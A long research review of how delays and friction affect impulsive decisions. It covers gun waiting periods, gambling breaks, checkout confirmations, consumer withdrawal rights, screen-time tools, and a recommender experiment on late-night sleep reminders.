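In *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, Donohue, Cai and Ravi argue that the usual statistical method may have inflated earlier estimates of how much firearm purchase delay laws reduce suicide. That method assumes, roughly, that a law has the same effect in every state and year, and it gives misleading results when the effect varies. Using a method that avoids this problem, they found a clear effect only among young adults. For people over 35, the estimated reductions were below 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to NBER's *Impulsivity, Firearm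 Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides*.

Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, also used newer methods but found the opposite pattern, with a 40% reduction among people aged 55 and over. They found that longer waits reduced suicides more, as one would expect if the delay itself helps. But when states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% and suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. Quicker access to guns cannot easily explain the rise in suicides by other means, so something else was probably changing in those states. Hadah and colleagues say that their estimates for adopting a waiting period may partly reflect other policies introduced around the same time.

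The studies all find that delays reduce gun deaths, but they differ on who benefits and by how much. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence as moderate for firearm suicides and total homicides, before most of the county studies appeared. A reduction of about 5% in gun suicides seems a safer estimate than 12%, and the 17% estimate for homicides seems high for a law that affects only newly bought guns.

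A waiting period can prevent gun deaths without preventing gun purchases, because a gun is especially dangerous while its owner is enraged or desperate, and that mood may pass during the delay. For a purchase such as a sofa, a waiting period helps only if it changes the buyer's decision, since a sofa the buyer regrets is just as much of a mistake if it arrives five days later.

*Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) provides better evidence on decisions, from a surge in demand for guns across the United States in 2012 and 2013. Online searches suggested that people in states with and without delays were equally interested in buying, but handgun sales rose less in states with delays. Short and long waits both had this effect, according to Tilburg University, where Schindler works. He suggests that impulsive people are less willing to pay now for a gun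 they will receive later. Present bias would have this effect when the delay falls between paying and receiving, which would explain why even a short wait reduced the rise in sales.

This finding is the most relevant to shopping in the gun research, and it supports delaying delivery rather than holding an order and asking the buyer again the next day.

### Breaks and blocks in gambling

Online gambling resembles a recommendation feed more closely than a gun shop does, because the customer makes many small purchases in quick succession. Players can lose track of time and money. IAGR's *Research review* explains that forced breaks of a few minutes or longer are meant to interrupt this.

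Waiting periods can also backfire. Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2015), in *Breaks in Play*, tested whether imposed breaks without any warning message reduced cravings among 141 university students, and found that breaks could increase them. One explanation they discuss is that interrupting a habit creates an unpleasant tension that drives people to go back and finish. They give the example of the phone game Candy Crush, which makes players who run out of lives wait several minutes or pay to continue. A news article they cite partly attributes the game's high income from purchases to these breaks.

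The sample was small and consisted of students, and craving is not the same as gambling. Figures from real casinos look more encouraging. GGB News' *Study*, a trade report, describes research on 60-minute compulsory breaks at British online casino sites, with data from 2,021 players at the operator SkillOnNet. After a break, 41% of high-volume players deposited no more money that day, and 44.9% placed no more bets. However, a player who has already been gambling for hours may have been close to stopping anyway. Judging the effect of the breaks would require knowing what share of similar players would have stopped at the same point without one.

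Both findings may be right. A few minutes might be long enough to frustrate a gambler but too short for the craving to fade, while an hour might be long enough for it to fade and for other things to intervene. If so, the worst length for a checkout delay might be a few minutes, when the shopper is still at the screen with a full basket. Nobody seems to have tested this on shoppers.

Some British banks let customers block gambling payments on their cards and make them wait, often for about two days, if they want to lift the block. This works like the spending limit that takes a day to raise. It has advantages over a forced break because customers choose it while calm and it covers every gambling site that takes the card, not just one operator's.

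### Learning to click through

A confirmation step works only while people notice it. Participants in the shopping experiments saw it once, on an unfamiliar site, which is when a step is most noticeable. Nochenson and Grossklags mention that the fraudulent offers exploit people's tendency to respond to what they expect to see instead of what is there. Someone who has pressed "Okay" on the same box 50 times expects to press it again. Purchases halved in their experiment, which is therefore probably close to the most a single click can achieve, and the effect would be smaller after a year of use.

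This is a reason to use steps sparingly. Suppose that a shopper places 50 orders a year and would regret five of them. A new confirmation step stops a regrettable order half the time, but becomes 5% less effective each time it appears. If it appears on every order, it stops about 0.9 of the five on average. If it appears only on the ten orders above £100, three of which the shopper would regret, it stops about 1.2 of them with a fifth of the interruptions. The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever shoppers pay less attention to a step the more often they see it and the mistakes are concentrated in orders that the shop can identify.

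Changing the content should help too. The amount a person has spent this month is different each time, while "Are you sure?" never changes.

Waiting periods don't have this weakness, because people can't click past them. But people can plan around them. A shopper who knows that every order takes a day to clear might immediately order anything mildly interesting, to have the option of buying it the next day. The FCA's rule largely avoids both problems because it applies to each customer only once per firm, but this also means it doesn't affect later purchases.

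### Buying somewhere else

A delay at one shop may send customers to another, an effect again measured most clearly in the gun research. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) reports Arnold and Priestley's finding that waiting periods reduced gun suicides most in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. Closer to the border, people could still get a gun quickly. If a drive of less than 50 miles can weaken a gun law, a shop that makes customers wait a day is unlikely to keep many of them when they can buy the same jacket from a rival in another browser tab.

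The casino figures have the same problem, because they come from one operator's sites and a player who stopped there may have carried on elsewhere. Researchers can check for this by following up with participants. In *Study 3 Survey Instrument*, Moser, Schoenebeck and Resnick asked participants some time later whether they had bought the product or something similar from another shop. A trial that counts only its own shop's sales will overstate the effect of a delay if some participants buy elsewhere.

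Displacement to other shops is less of a problem when the friction applies to the buyer's payments rather than to one shop, as with a bank's gambling block. A bank could hold any card payment above a limit the customer has set, whichever shop requested it. A rule that bound every shop would also prevent displacement, but it would slow down every buyer.

### Fewer purchases and fewer regrets

None of the shopping experiments shows that people felt less regret. Sin and colleagues measured urges, and the clothing researchers measured desire and stated likelihood of buying. Nochenson and Grossklags avoided the question of regret by making the extra song worthless, so every purchase they prevented was a gain. If the offer had been good, the same button might have stopped people from buying something they wanted.

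Like returns, satisfaction surveys can miss purchases that did people no good. Even in that experiment, those who bought the second copy rated the offer 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 among those who declined. Some buyers had presumably misunderstood what they were buying, and others may have been justifying the purchase to themselves.

Suppose a shop takes 1,000 orders, of which buyers will regret 250, and an overnight hold cuts the total to 900. If the 100 missing orders are typical, buyers would have regretted 25 of them, and the share of regretted orders among the rest is still 25%. If the hold works well and buyers would have regretted 60 of the missing orders, the share falls to 21%. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take replies from about 1,800 buyers with the hold and 1,800 without. That is many times the size of the groups in these experiments, which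 partly explains the lack of findings on regret.

Retailers have a commercial reason to care about regret, because customers return some of what they regret buying. *Can Friction Improve Your Customers’ Experiences?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that giving customers time to consider when they are about to pay can increase satisfaction and loyalty and save the firm money. It acknowledges that most managers fear the opposite. Many shoppers already leave without paying, and a pause gives them another chance to do so. The one-click customers in Unal and Park's study sent back only slightly more than before, so slowing them down again would probably save little on returns.

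More thought does not always make people happier with their choice either. The same article cites research by Carmon, Wertenbroch and Zeelenberg, who found that deliberating can make people attached to the options they are considering, so that choosing one feels like losing the others. A shopper who spends a night deciding between two coats may be less happy with whichever one they buy. This matters less when there is only one option and the alternative is to keep the money.

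A retailer could settle much of this by testing overnight holds on its own customers. *Cooling off and the effects of mandatory breaks in online gambling* reports a similar experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned 23,234 customers of Norsk Tipping, a Norwegian gambling operator, to compulsory breaks of different lengths for a month and recorded how soon they began gambling again. The retailer would also need to follow up the customers who did not buy.

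## The right to cancel after a purchase

Under a withdrawal right, the sale goes through at once and stands unless the buyer contacts the seller and, usually, sends the goods back. Buyers who forget, or can't be bothered, therefore keep the item. If the order instead lapsed unless the buyer confirmed it the next day, those buyers would end up without it.

### What the law allows

The American doorstep-selling rule covers only sales in which the seller approaches the buyer in person, away from the seller's place of business. The minimum purchase is still $25 for sales in the buyer's home, but the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) raised it to $130 for sales elsewhere, such as in a rented hall. According to UpCounsel, a legal-services company, the rule excludes most store, online, telephone and mail purchases. An American who buys a jacket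 through a feed generally depends on the shop's returns policy.

European law is much broader. *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) gives people who buy at a distance 14 days to withdraw. The exceptions include perishable and made-to-order goods. Buyers of downloads and streams lose the right if they agree to immediate supply and acknowledge that this ends it. The seller must also confirm both. If any of these steps is missing, the seller can't charge a buyer who then withdraws.

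Until this year, shoppers who wanted to cancel often had to search for a form, write an email or work through customer support, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell through websites or apps have had to provide an online withdrawal function, a requirement that covers most consumer e-commerce in the EU, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* sets out the requirements. The trader must display the function prominently for the whole withdrawal period, under the words "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The buyer gives a name and an electronic address, identifies the contract, then presses a second button labelled "confirm withdrawal". The trader must then send a receipt showing the date and time.

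The second button is a reasonable confirmation step because it guards against accidental cancellation. The buyer still has to post the goods back.

Under the same directive, if a buyer of financial services received the contract information less than a day before signing, the trader must send a reminder one to seven days after signing that explains how to withdraw. Buyers have no right to withdraw from contracts for shares, currencies and other products whose price moves with the market, since they could otherwise wait and cancel whenever the price fell.

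### How rarely American buyers cancel

*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a 2010 telephone survey of American businesses about how often customers used their right to cancel. Of the 1,875 businesses called, 200 responded. Most were home improvement contractors, who often have to offer three days to cancel because state law gives them a claim on the customer's house. Of the 155 businesses that gave customers written notice of the right, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled.

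Telling customers about the right aloud seemed to make cancellations more likely. Among sellers who relied on the written notice alone, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller gave a reason for not mentioning it: "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

Sovern didn't assign sellers to speak or stay silent, so the two groups may differ in other ways, including size. A contractor with only 20 customers will probably never have seen a cancellation even if 2% of buyers cancel. Only about one business in ten answered, and those may treat customers better than the rest. The sample also included no pure door-to-door sellers because Sovern found them too rare to survey.

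Older evidence also suggests that consumers rarely use the right to cancel. In 1981 the FTC sponsored a survey of more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something that the rule covered. None had used the rule to cancel. In a companion survey, 100 executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

### Why buyers keep what they regret

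To cancel, a buyer must know about the right, regret the purchase in time, be willing to give the item up, and then act. Some buyers drop out at each stage.

Ignorance of the right explains part of the problem, but probably less than one might expect. In the 1981 consumer survey, 43% of respondents mentioned the three-day right unprompted, and another 41% said they knew of it after the interviewer described it. The second figure is doubtful, because people tend to say they have heard of something when asked.

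Timing may matter more. About 82% of the buyers in that survey received their goods after the three days had passed, so they had to decide whether to cancel before they had used the product. Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract*, 2014) that consumers often don't realise they want to cancel until it is too late. The European cancellation period for goods avoids most of this problem because it starts at delivery.

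Having the goods creates another obstacle to cancelling, because people value things more once they own them. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Sovern describes, some people received a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten of each group refused to swap. Since the researchers had handed out the items arbitrarily, roughly half should have preferred the other one. In another study, people who received a coupon for a restaurant liked that restaurant more, so attachment may begin before the goods arrive. People also tend to underestimate how attached they will become.

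The effort of returning an item can also stop people from using the right to cancel. Suppose that returning a jacket would bring a benefit worth 20 later, and that packing and posting it takes effort worth 15 on the day. A person with a β of 0.7 values returning it tomorrow at 0.7 × (20 − 15) = 3.5, so they plan to do it. When tomorrow comes, the value is 0.7 × 20 − 15 = −1, so they put it off again, and the same happens every day up to and including the fourteenth, when the right expires. If the effort were worth only 8, they would still put it off at first, but on the last day they would value returning the jacket at 0.7 × 20 − 8 = 6 and would do it. The deadline therefore helps only when the effort is small enough to seem worthwhile on the day.

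The 1981 survey asked buyers who were less than very satisfied why they had done nothing. Of these, 63% said they weren't that dissatisfied, 27% thought complaining would do no good, 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson, and 19% said it was too much trouble. The percentages are rough because the group had only 28 people. The concern about offending a salesperson wouldn't apply to purchases on a website.

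Asking buyers to decide again may work better than waiting for them to act. *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* (Harrison) reports that people offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. A seller who requires confirmation after a waiting period is, in effect, asking the same question.

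Low use could also mean that the right is working, if sellers who fear cancellations stop pressing people into bad purchases. Sovern considered this implausible in 2014 because cancellations were too rare to be a good deterrent. He was more open to it in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), where he said that sellers might be offering better deals or that the right might not be doing any good. Cancellation rates can't show which explanation is correct, since they would be low in either case.

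### How sellers can adapt

Economic models show what happens when sellers change their prices and sales pitches in response to the law. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) considers a single seller whose customers are excited about the product on some days and not on others. The customers have projection bias, so they overestimate how much their future feelings will resemble today's.

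Suppose the product is worth 100 to someone who is excited when they use it and 20 to someone who isn't, that the two states are equally likely, and that α is 0.5. The product is worth 60 on average, but an excited customer expects 80 and an unexcited one expects 40. If each unit costs the seller 24, the most profitable prices are as follows.

| Rule | Price | Who ends up with the product | Average gain per customer |
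|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | The half who were excited when deciding | −10 |
| Waiting period, then confirmation | 40 | Everyone | +20 |
| Withdrawal right | 100 | The quarter who were excited both times | 0 |

With no rule, the seller earns the most by charging excited customers more than the product will be worth to them. A waiting period makes this less profitable, because only people who are excited twice will confirm a purchase at a price of 80. The seller then earns slightly more by cutting the price to 40 and selling to everybody. Under a withdrawal right, customers make the final decision with the product in front of them, so nobody keeps it at a loss. But those who are still excited will pay 100, so the seller raises the price to 100.

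The ranking of the two rules depends on the figures. If each unit costs 40 instead of 24, the seller keeps the price at 80 under a waiting period and customers lose 5 on average, whereas under a withdrawal right they neither gain nor lose. Michel and Stenzel conclude that neither rule is always better. Their main model assumes that returns are free and the seller has no competitors. A shop whose customers could easily switch to a competitor would find it harder to charge 100.

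*Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2013) models sales pressure with a seller who knows something about whether the product suits a particular customer and can tell the truth or exaggerate. Customers who know the seller may exaggerate have more reason to trust the advice if the refund is generous, because a seller who pays for returns gains less from pushing unsuitable goods. Credulous customers believe whatever they hear and don't expect to return anything, so the seller advises all of them to buy and offers a poor refund.

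Suppose that a product may be worth anything from 0 to 100 to a credulous buyer, with every value equally likely, and that the seller can recover 40 from a returned unit. The seller then charges 100, refunds only 20, and leaves buyers worse off by 48 on average. A law setting a minimum refund of 40 cuts the loss only to 42. The larger benefit comes when the minimum refund is above 40, because the seller then loses money on each return and begins to turn away people whom the product is unlikely to suit.

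A minimum refund of 40 wouldn't affect sellers whose customers are sceptical, since they already offer more. A minimum high enough to affect them would reduce the total gains from trade and leave customers no better off. If the law required a full refund, the market in the model would collapse because everyone would take the product home to try it. European law does require a full refund, yet online shops survive. One likely reason is that returning things takes trouble, which the model leaves out.

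### Returns and their cost

People do return things when the process is familiar and they have the goods in hand. American retailers took back goods worth 8.77% of sales in 2012, according to a trade survey that Sovern cites, and a 2008 report put the rate for online shops at around 7%. Clothes bought online are returned far more often than most goods, partly because shoppers can't try them on first and some order two sizes intending to keep one. A high return rate in fashion therefore shows that people will use a right to return goods when it is easy, but it is weak evidence of how many of them bought on impulse. Store returns also include unwanted gifts and some fraud.

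Opponents of the early cooling-off laws expected ruinous costs. Amway's general counsel told a Senate subcommittee that the bill before it would mean the "total destruction of our industry". But in Sovern's survey, 83% of the businesses that answered the question said the right had cost them nothing or very little. When the FTC asked for comments on its rule in 2009, only one merchant objected, a seller of fresh fish. He complained that by the time he could collect a cancelled order, the customer would have had the fish for weeks and could keep it for free.

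A contractor who waits three days before starting work has little to undo if the customer cancels, but an online shop has already shipped the parcel. Suppose each return costs a shop 6 in postage, inspection and lost value. The shop has to recover this from the orders that customers keep, so careful shoppers pay for returns too. If a third of orders come back, that comes to 3 for each order kept, and if half come back, it comes to 6.

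### Does an easy return encourage impulse buying?

A purchase that feels reversible is easier to make. Suppose a jacket costs 50, and a shopper thinks it equally likely to be worth 70 or 20 to them once they have tried it on. Without a right to return it, they expect a value of 45 and don't buy. If they can return it, with effort equivalent to losing 5, they expect to gain 20 half the time and lose 5 the other half, so they buy. But if they keep a jacket that disappoints them, they lose 30. Over many such purchases, the right makes this shopper better off only if they return more than 40% of the disappointing jackets.

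It is uncertain whether real shoppers manage that. Sovern cites research by Lynch and Zauberman suggesting that people expect to follow through on opting out and then don't find the time. This shopper could fail to act up to 60% of the time without ending up worse off. About 87% of the less satisfied buyers in the 1981 survey did nothing, though the group was tiny and many of its members weren't very unhappy. Sellers are divided on the first half of the objection. Of Sovern's respondents, 31% said buyers were more willing to buy because they could cancel, and 58% said they weren't. Most of these respondents sell home improvements, which few customers order on a whim.

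This theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A shop could test it by randomly showing customers the returns policy either beside the "Buy" button or only in the small print. It could then count purchases, returns and, a month later, the items customers had kept but wished they had returned.

### Which impulse purchases the right reaches

A withdrawal right suits an impulse purchase like the hammock. The excitement fades before the parcel arrives, the buyer can inspect the item, and the price is high enough to justify a trip to the post office. The right is less useful for a £12 T-shirt, which people may keep because sending it back is a nuisance.

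The right to cancel offers little protection for purchases that people consume at once. A player who has run out of lives will tick a box giving up the right to get more immediately. A film or a takeaway is finished within about two hours. These are also the purchases that present bias explains best. Many are small, so even a player who kept the right might not think a refund on any one of them worth claiming, even if they added up to £80 over a month.

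The European right to cancel excludes impulse purchases of shares and currencies for a different reason, which is that their prices fluctuate. Protection for these purchases has to come before the sale, as with Britain's 24-hour wait for new crypto customers.

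## Pauses in the feed and how recommenders adapt to them

Time spent scrolling can't be returned like a purchase, so friction on a feed has to act before or during the session. Designers have tried delaying the opening of an app, capping daily use and interrupting long sessions. The evidence is better than for shopping in one respect, because phones record how long people spend in each app. But a recommender keeps learning from what people do, including how they respond to interruptions.

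### A pause before the app opens

The phone app one sec adds a pause before apps that users want to open less, usually social media. When a user taps one of their chosen apps, one sec shows a short animation, such as a breathing exercise, which lasts six seconds by default. It then offers buttons to continue or leave.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 people for six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. Participants backed out 36% of the time when the pause appeared, and by the end they were opening the chosen apps 57% less often. If about 36% of taps ended at the pause, people must also have been tapping on the apps roughly a third less often to account for that fall, which suggests that the pause weakened the habit of reaching for them.

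The researchers also tested the parts of the pause separately. The option to leave reduced use the most, and the delay also reduced it, but the message inviting people to think again did not. Most apps start playing something as soon as they open, so a person who tapped out of habit never gets a moment when leaving is as easy as staying. The result for the message seems to conflict with Sin and colleagues' finding that reflection lowered shoppers' urge to buy, but those shoppers had to write down three reasons, which takes more thought than reading a sentence. At a checkout, the equivalent of the option to leave would be a "Don't buy" button as large as "Pay now". The FCA already requires something like it at the end of the 24-hour wait for crypto.

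According to one sec's company blog, Riedel's company makes the app and Grüning is on the team. The participants had only just started using it. People who install such an app have usually decided to cut down, so some of the fall may come from that decision.

*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.3 million app openings that one sec interrupted with a pause. They came from 1,039 existing users, who had used one sec for 13.4 weeks on average. Users backed out 33% of the time. Both the number of attempts to open an app and the share abandoned at the pause dropped steeply at first and then levelled off.

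A falling share of abandoned attempts could mean that the pause is wearing off or that fewer attempts are absent-minded. Someone who goes from 20 attempts a day, half of them abandoned, to 8 attempts, a quarter of them abandoned, opens the app 6 times a day instead of 10. Users described both effects: one said they now opened apps with a purpose and so usually continued, while another had grown used to the wait, which no longer stopped them as it once had.

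About 27% of the users took at least one break of more than two days from one sec. Attempts to open the target apps rose in the hours before a break, and people were more likely to start a break on a Friday. So some people switch the friction off when it is most in their way. Haliburton and colleagues recruited through a banner inside one sec, so their sample excludes everyone who had permanently deleted it.

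Few people seem to use the app to curb impulse buying. Social media apps accounted for 81% of the interrupted openings and shopping apps for 0.3%, partly because people open Instagram far more often than shopping apps. One user had added Amazon to see whether it would save money, but did not yet know.

### Limits that people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested time limits on phone apps. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily limit for each of their other apps. Any change to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit once they reached it.

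This design closely matches the theory of present bias, since people decide today how much they may scroll tomorrow. It reduced participants' use of six tempting apps, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and the effect faded only slightly. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

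Allcott and colleagues separately paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the next three. Using an app less today therefore seems to make it less attractive later, so friction that lasts a few weeks might still reduce use after it ends.

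They combined the two results in a model, which attributes 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. This is more than double the effect of the limits because each extra session also strengthens the habit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later brief for policymakers, put the figure below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. The same limit for everyone would do nothing useful for the 22%.

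Participants with access to limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones longer than they intended. But their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

Participants in the experiment also got help setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limit feature would have had a smaller effect without this help. The built-in tools on most phones don't offer it, and they let the owner override a limit at once.

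### How long a pause has to be

Some participants in the limits experiment could extend a limit after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes. Allcott and colleagues are comparing these groups in ongoing work with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. The idea is that people are less tempted when they are deciding about viewing that is still minutes away, so a delay keeps the limit flexible without making it useless.

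Paying viewers on an American platform that sells dramas in one-minute episodes watched 82.1% more than they had intended, according to a study by the Princeton economist Renjie Bao, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). At that rate, a person who planned on 50 minutes would watch about 91. Viewers buy credit from a menu on which the price does not rise in proportion to the amount, so Bao could infer from their choices how much they planned to watch.

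Bao estimates that temptation extends about 11.2 minutes ahead. Someone deciding whether to watch one more minute is tempted by that whole minute, and faces the same decision a minute later. If they had to choose a 30-minute block, they would judge about 19 of those minutes calmly. *Just One More Clip*, a paper on Bao's website, also makes this argument and concludes that short formats worsen self-control problems because each decision covers less time than the temptation does. In Bao's simulations, bundling episodes into larger units, setting default limits and adding breaks all left viewers better off in the long run.

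If the figure carries over to social media, users would still be tempted for about nine minutes after a two-minute delay and about six minutes after a five-minute delay. A 20-minute delay would outlast the temptation, so it should work much better. However, Bao's viewers were paying for serial dramas, and the pull of a cliffhanger may last longer or shorter than that of a feed.

The app one sec imposes a six-second pause, which is too short to outlast an 11-minute temptation, so it must work in some other way. The pause comes before the person has seen anything, when a tap is more likely to be a reflex than a craving. The same pause in the middle of a gripping session would probably achieve less.

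### Interrupting a long session

Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tested interruptions at that later point. For seven days, 104 people used an Android app that detected continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes it triggered one of three interventions at random:

- **Pop-up:** a message suggesting a break.
- **Visual friction:** the video became gradually harder to see over about three and a half minutes.
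- **Haptic friction:** the phone vibrated more and more strongly over the same period.

The pop-up got people to stop scrolling soonest. But people who didn't act on it at once rated the experience much worse, while ratings of the visual friction held steady as it grew stronger. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between cutting scrolling quickly and using methods people will tolerate.

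Personality mattered more than circumstances such as mood or location. People with low impulsivity responded about equally well to all three designs. Highly impulsive people did best with the pop-up, perhaps because its prompt to take a break was explicit and the gradual changes were too subtle. This is a little surprising, since one might expect impulsive people to dismiss a pop-up and keep scrolling.

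Participants rated an intervention after it had led them to stop, so the ratings provide little information about sessions in which it failed. The study compared the three designs with each other but had no group that scrolled without interruption. It also lasted a week, which is too short to show whether people would learn to ignore the pop-up.

A feed can also have too much friction. Meinhardt and colleagues describe an earlier design by Ruiz and colleagues that made people interact with each post before they could scroll on. Users paid more attention to individual posts, but the repetition frustrated them.

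### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok introduced what it called a 60-minute daily limit for minors. Kentucky, which is suing the company, argues that users could easily bypass or disable it. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, citing parts of the complaint that the state had meant to keep secret, TikTok's own experiment found that the prompts cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, a fall of 1.4%.

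The complaint alleges that an executive approved the feature only on condition that it barely affected the company's "core metrics", and that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that, according to internal documents, TikTok measured success partly by "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

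According to Louisville Public Media (2024), the filing also concedes that the fall was much smaller than TikTok had expected and approved as acceptable. The company was evidently willing to lose some viewing time. Kentucky objects that TikTok did nothing to improve the prompt after seeing the result. TikTok responded that the lawsuit cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context, and that it stands by its safeguards.

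### Volunteers and everyone else

Volunteering surely helps explain why self-set limits produced a 16% reduction and TikTok's prompt only 1.4%. Apart from TikTok's teenagers, the people in these studies had all agreed to install software that would interrupt them or record their use. But the comparison doesn't show that friction works only on volunteers, because the two measures differ in other ways. Allcott and colleagues' limits closed the app, while TikTok's prompt was easy to skip, and TikTok loses advertising revenue when its prompt works.

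Even people who choose to use scrolling reminders drift away from them. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* describes an app that reminds people to stop scrolling. Of its 472 users who still checked in every day, 252 were receiving no reminders, because they had turned them off or set the threshold too high to trigger them. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, the people who used built-in iPhone reminders began to return to their old patterns after a few days.

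Less use doesn't always bring the other benefits that people hope for. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a three-week randomised trial of 70 iPhone users, some of whom received full-screen reminders when they passed a limit they had set. Those who got the reminders spent less time on the apps that troubled them most, but neither their scores for problematic social media use nor their belief in their own self-control improved significantly. Haliburton and colleagues cite a systematic review that found few long-term evaluations of such tools in everyday life, so it is hard to say which of these results would last.

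Zheng and Choe (2026) argue in *To Stop or Not to Stop* that phone use is a problem only when someone wants to stop and doesn't. Interrupting a person who wants to continue, or who is about to stop anyway, threatens their sense of freedom and can make them resist, so even willing users may resent it. In their study, 37 Android users answered up to 16 surveys a day for at least two weeks, rating from 1 to 10 whether they should stop or continue using their phone. An app recorded how long they kept using it after each survey.

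The gap between intention and behaviour varied with factors including the time, the app, the kind of interaction and the person's gender. A rule such as "interrupt after 15 minutes" uses almost none of this information. Zheng and Choe built models that predict the gap as it happens, which could let an app interrupt people only when they need help. They did not test an intervention.

Everyone who took part in the study said they were interested in using their phone less and used it for at least three hours a day. The researchers excluded five people who chose the strongest "continue" answer more than 95% of the time. These five, about one in eight of those who completed the study, said they wanted to cut down in general but hardly ever wanted to stop at any particular moment.

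Allcott and colleagues suggest that platforms could set default limits that users are free to adjust or turn off. Such defaults would reach people who never opt in to limits. TikTok's prompt was a default of this kind, and its small effect suggests that success depends heavily on how hard the default is to skip.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

The recommender may also change as people respond to friction, and a large field experiment suggests that this can reverse the effect of a campaign. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Each day, the average user sees about 400 recommended videos and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

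The platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, in which they warmly told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it promoted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random 10% of its users. Its recommender ranks videos by a personal score, and for these users it added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder clip:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b$$

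If a video needs a score of 0.65 to reach someone's feed, a bonus of 0.10 lets in a reminder clip that scored 0.60, and another video drops out. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so the campaign changed at most one recommendation per person.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the promoted group with 100,000 from the rest. The changes below are relative to the users without the promotion.

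| Measure | During the campaign | Over the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Between +3.6% and +6.9% |
| Total time in the app | +2.18% | About +1% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Time watching videos | +2.71% | Smaller gains that persisted for some weeks |
| Time watching live streams | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Average use is 1.8 hours a day, which makes the rise in total use a little over two minutes. TikTok's prompt reduced use by about a minute and a half, so both effects are small for the typical user.

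These averages cover everyone in the promoted group, but only 18.5% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a clip because of the promotion. That percentage is probably too high because the increase is divided by the average user's late-night viewing, and roughly a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. The people who saw the clips must have been watching during those hours, so their usual late-night viewing was higher than average.

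### What the recommender learned

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what the clips revealed about viewers' tastes. Suppose a viewer would finish 60% of celebrity videos, but the system estimates 20%. It rarely shows her any, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. Changing the recommendations also has a drawback, and weak evidence isn't enough to justify the change. The error can therefore last indefinitely.

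The campaign broke this pattern by showing her a celebrity. If she watched the clip, the system became more likely to show her a few more celebrity videos, and her response to those could lead it to show more. The celebrity was telling her to go to bed, but the system recorded only that she liked the celebrity. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration, because the campaign made the recommender try something it would otherwise have skipped. The well-being campaign thus supplied data for the anticipatory loop.

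The strongest evidence is that the effect outlasted the promotion, which passing curiosity about the clips would not explain. During the campaign week, the share of recommendations in the video feed also rose by 3.9% for games, 2.2% for anime and 1.5% for celebrity entertainment, and fell by 2.4% for books. Across 38 categories, the largest gains were in those that keen viewers of celebrity content had also tended to watch. Viewing of live streams, which the video feed's ranking does not cover, did not change.

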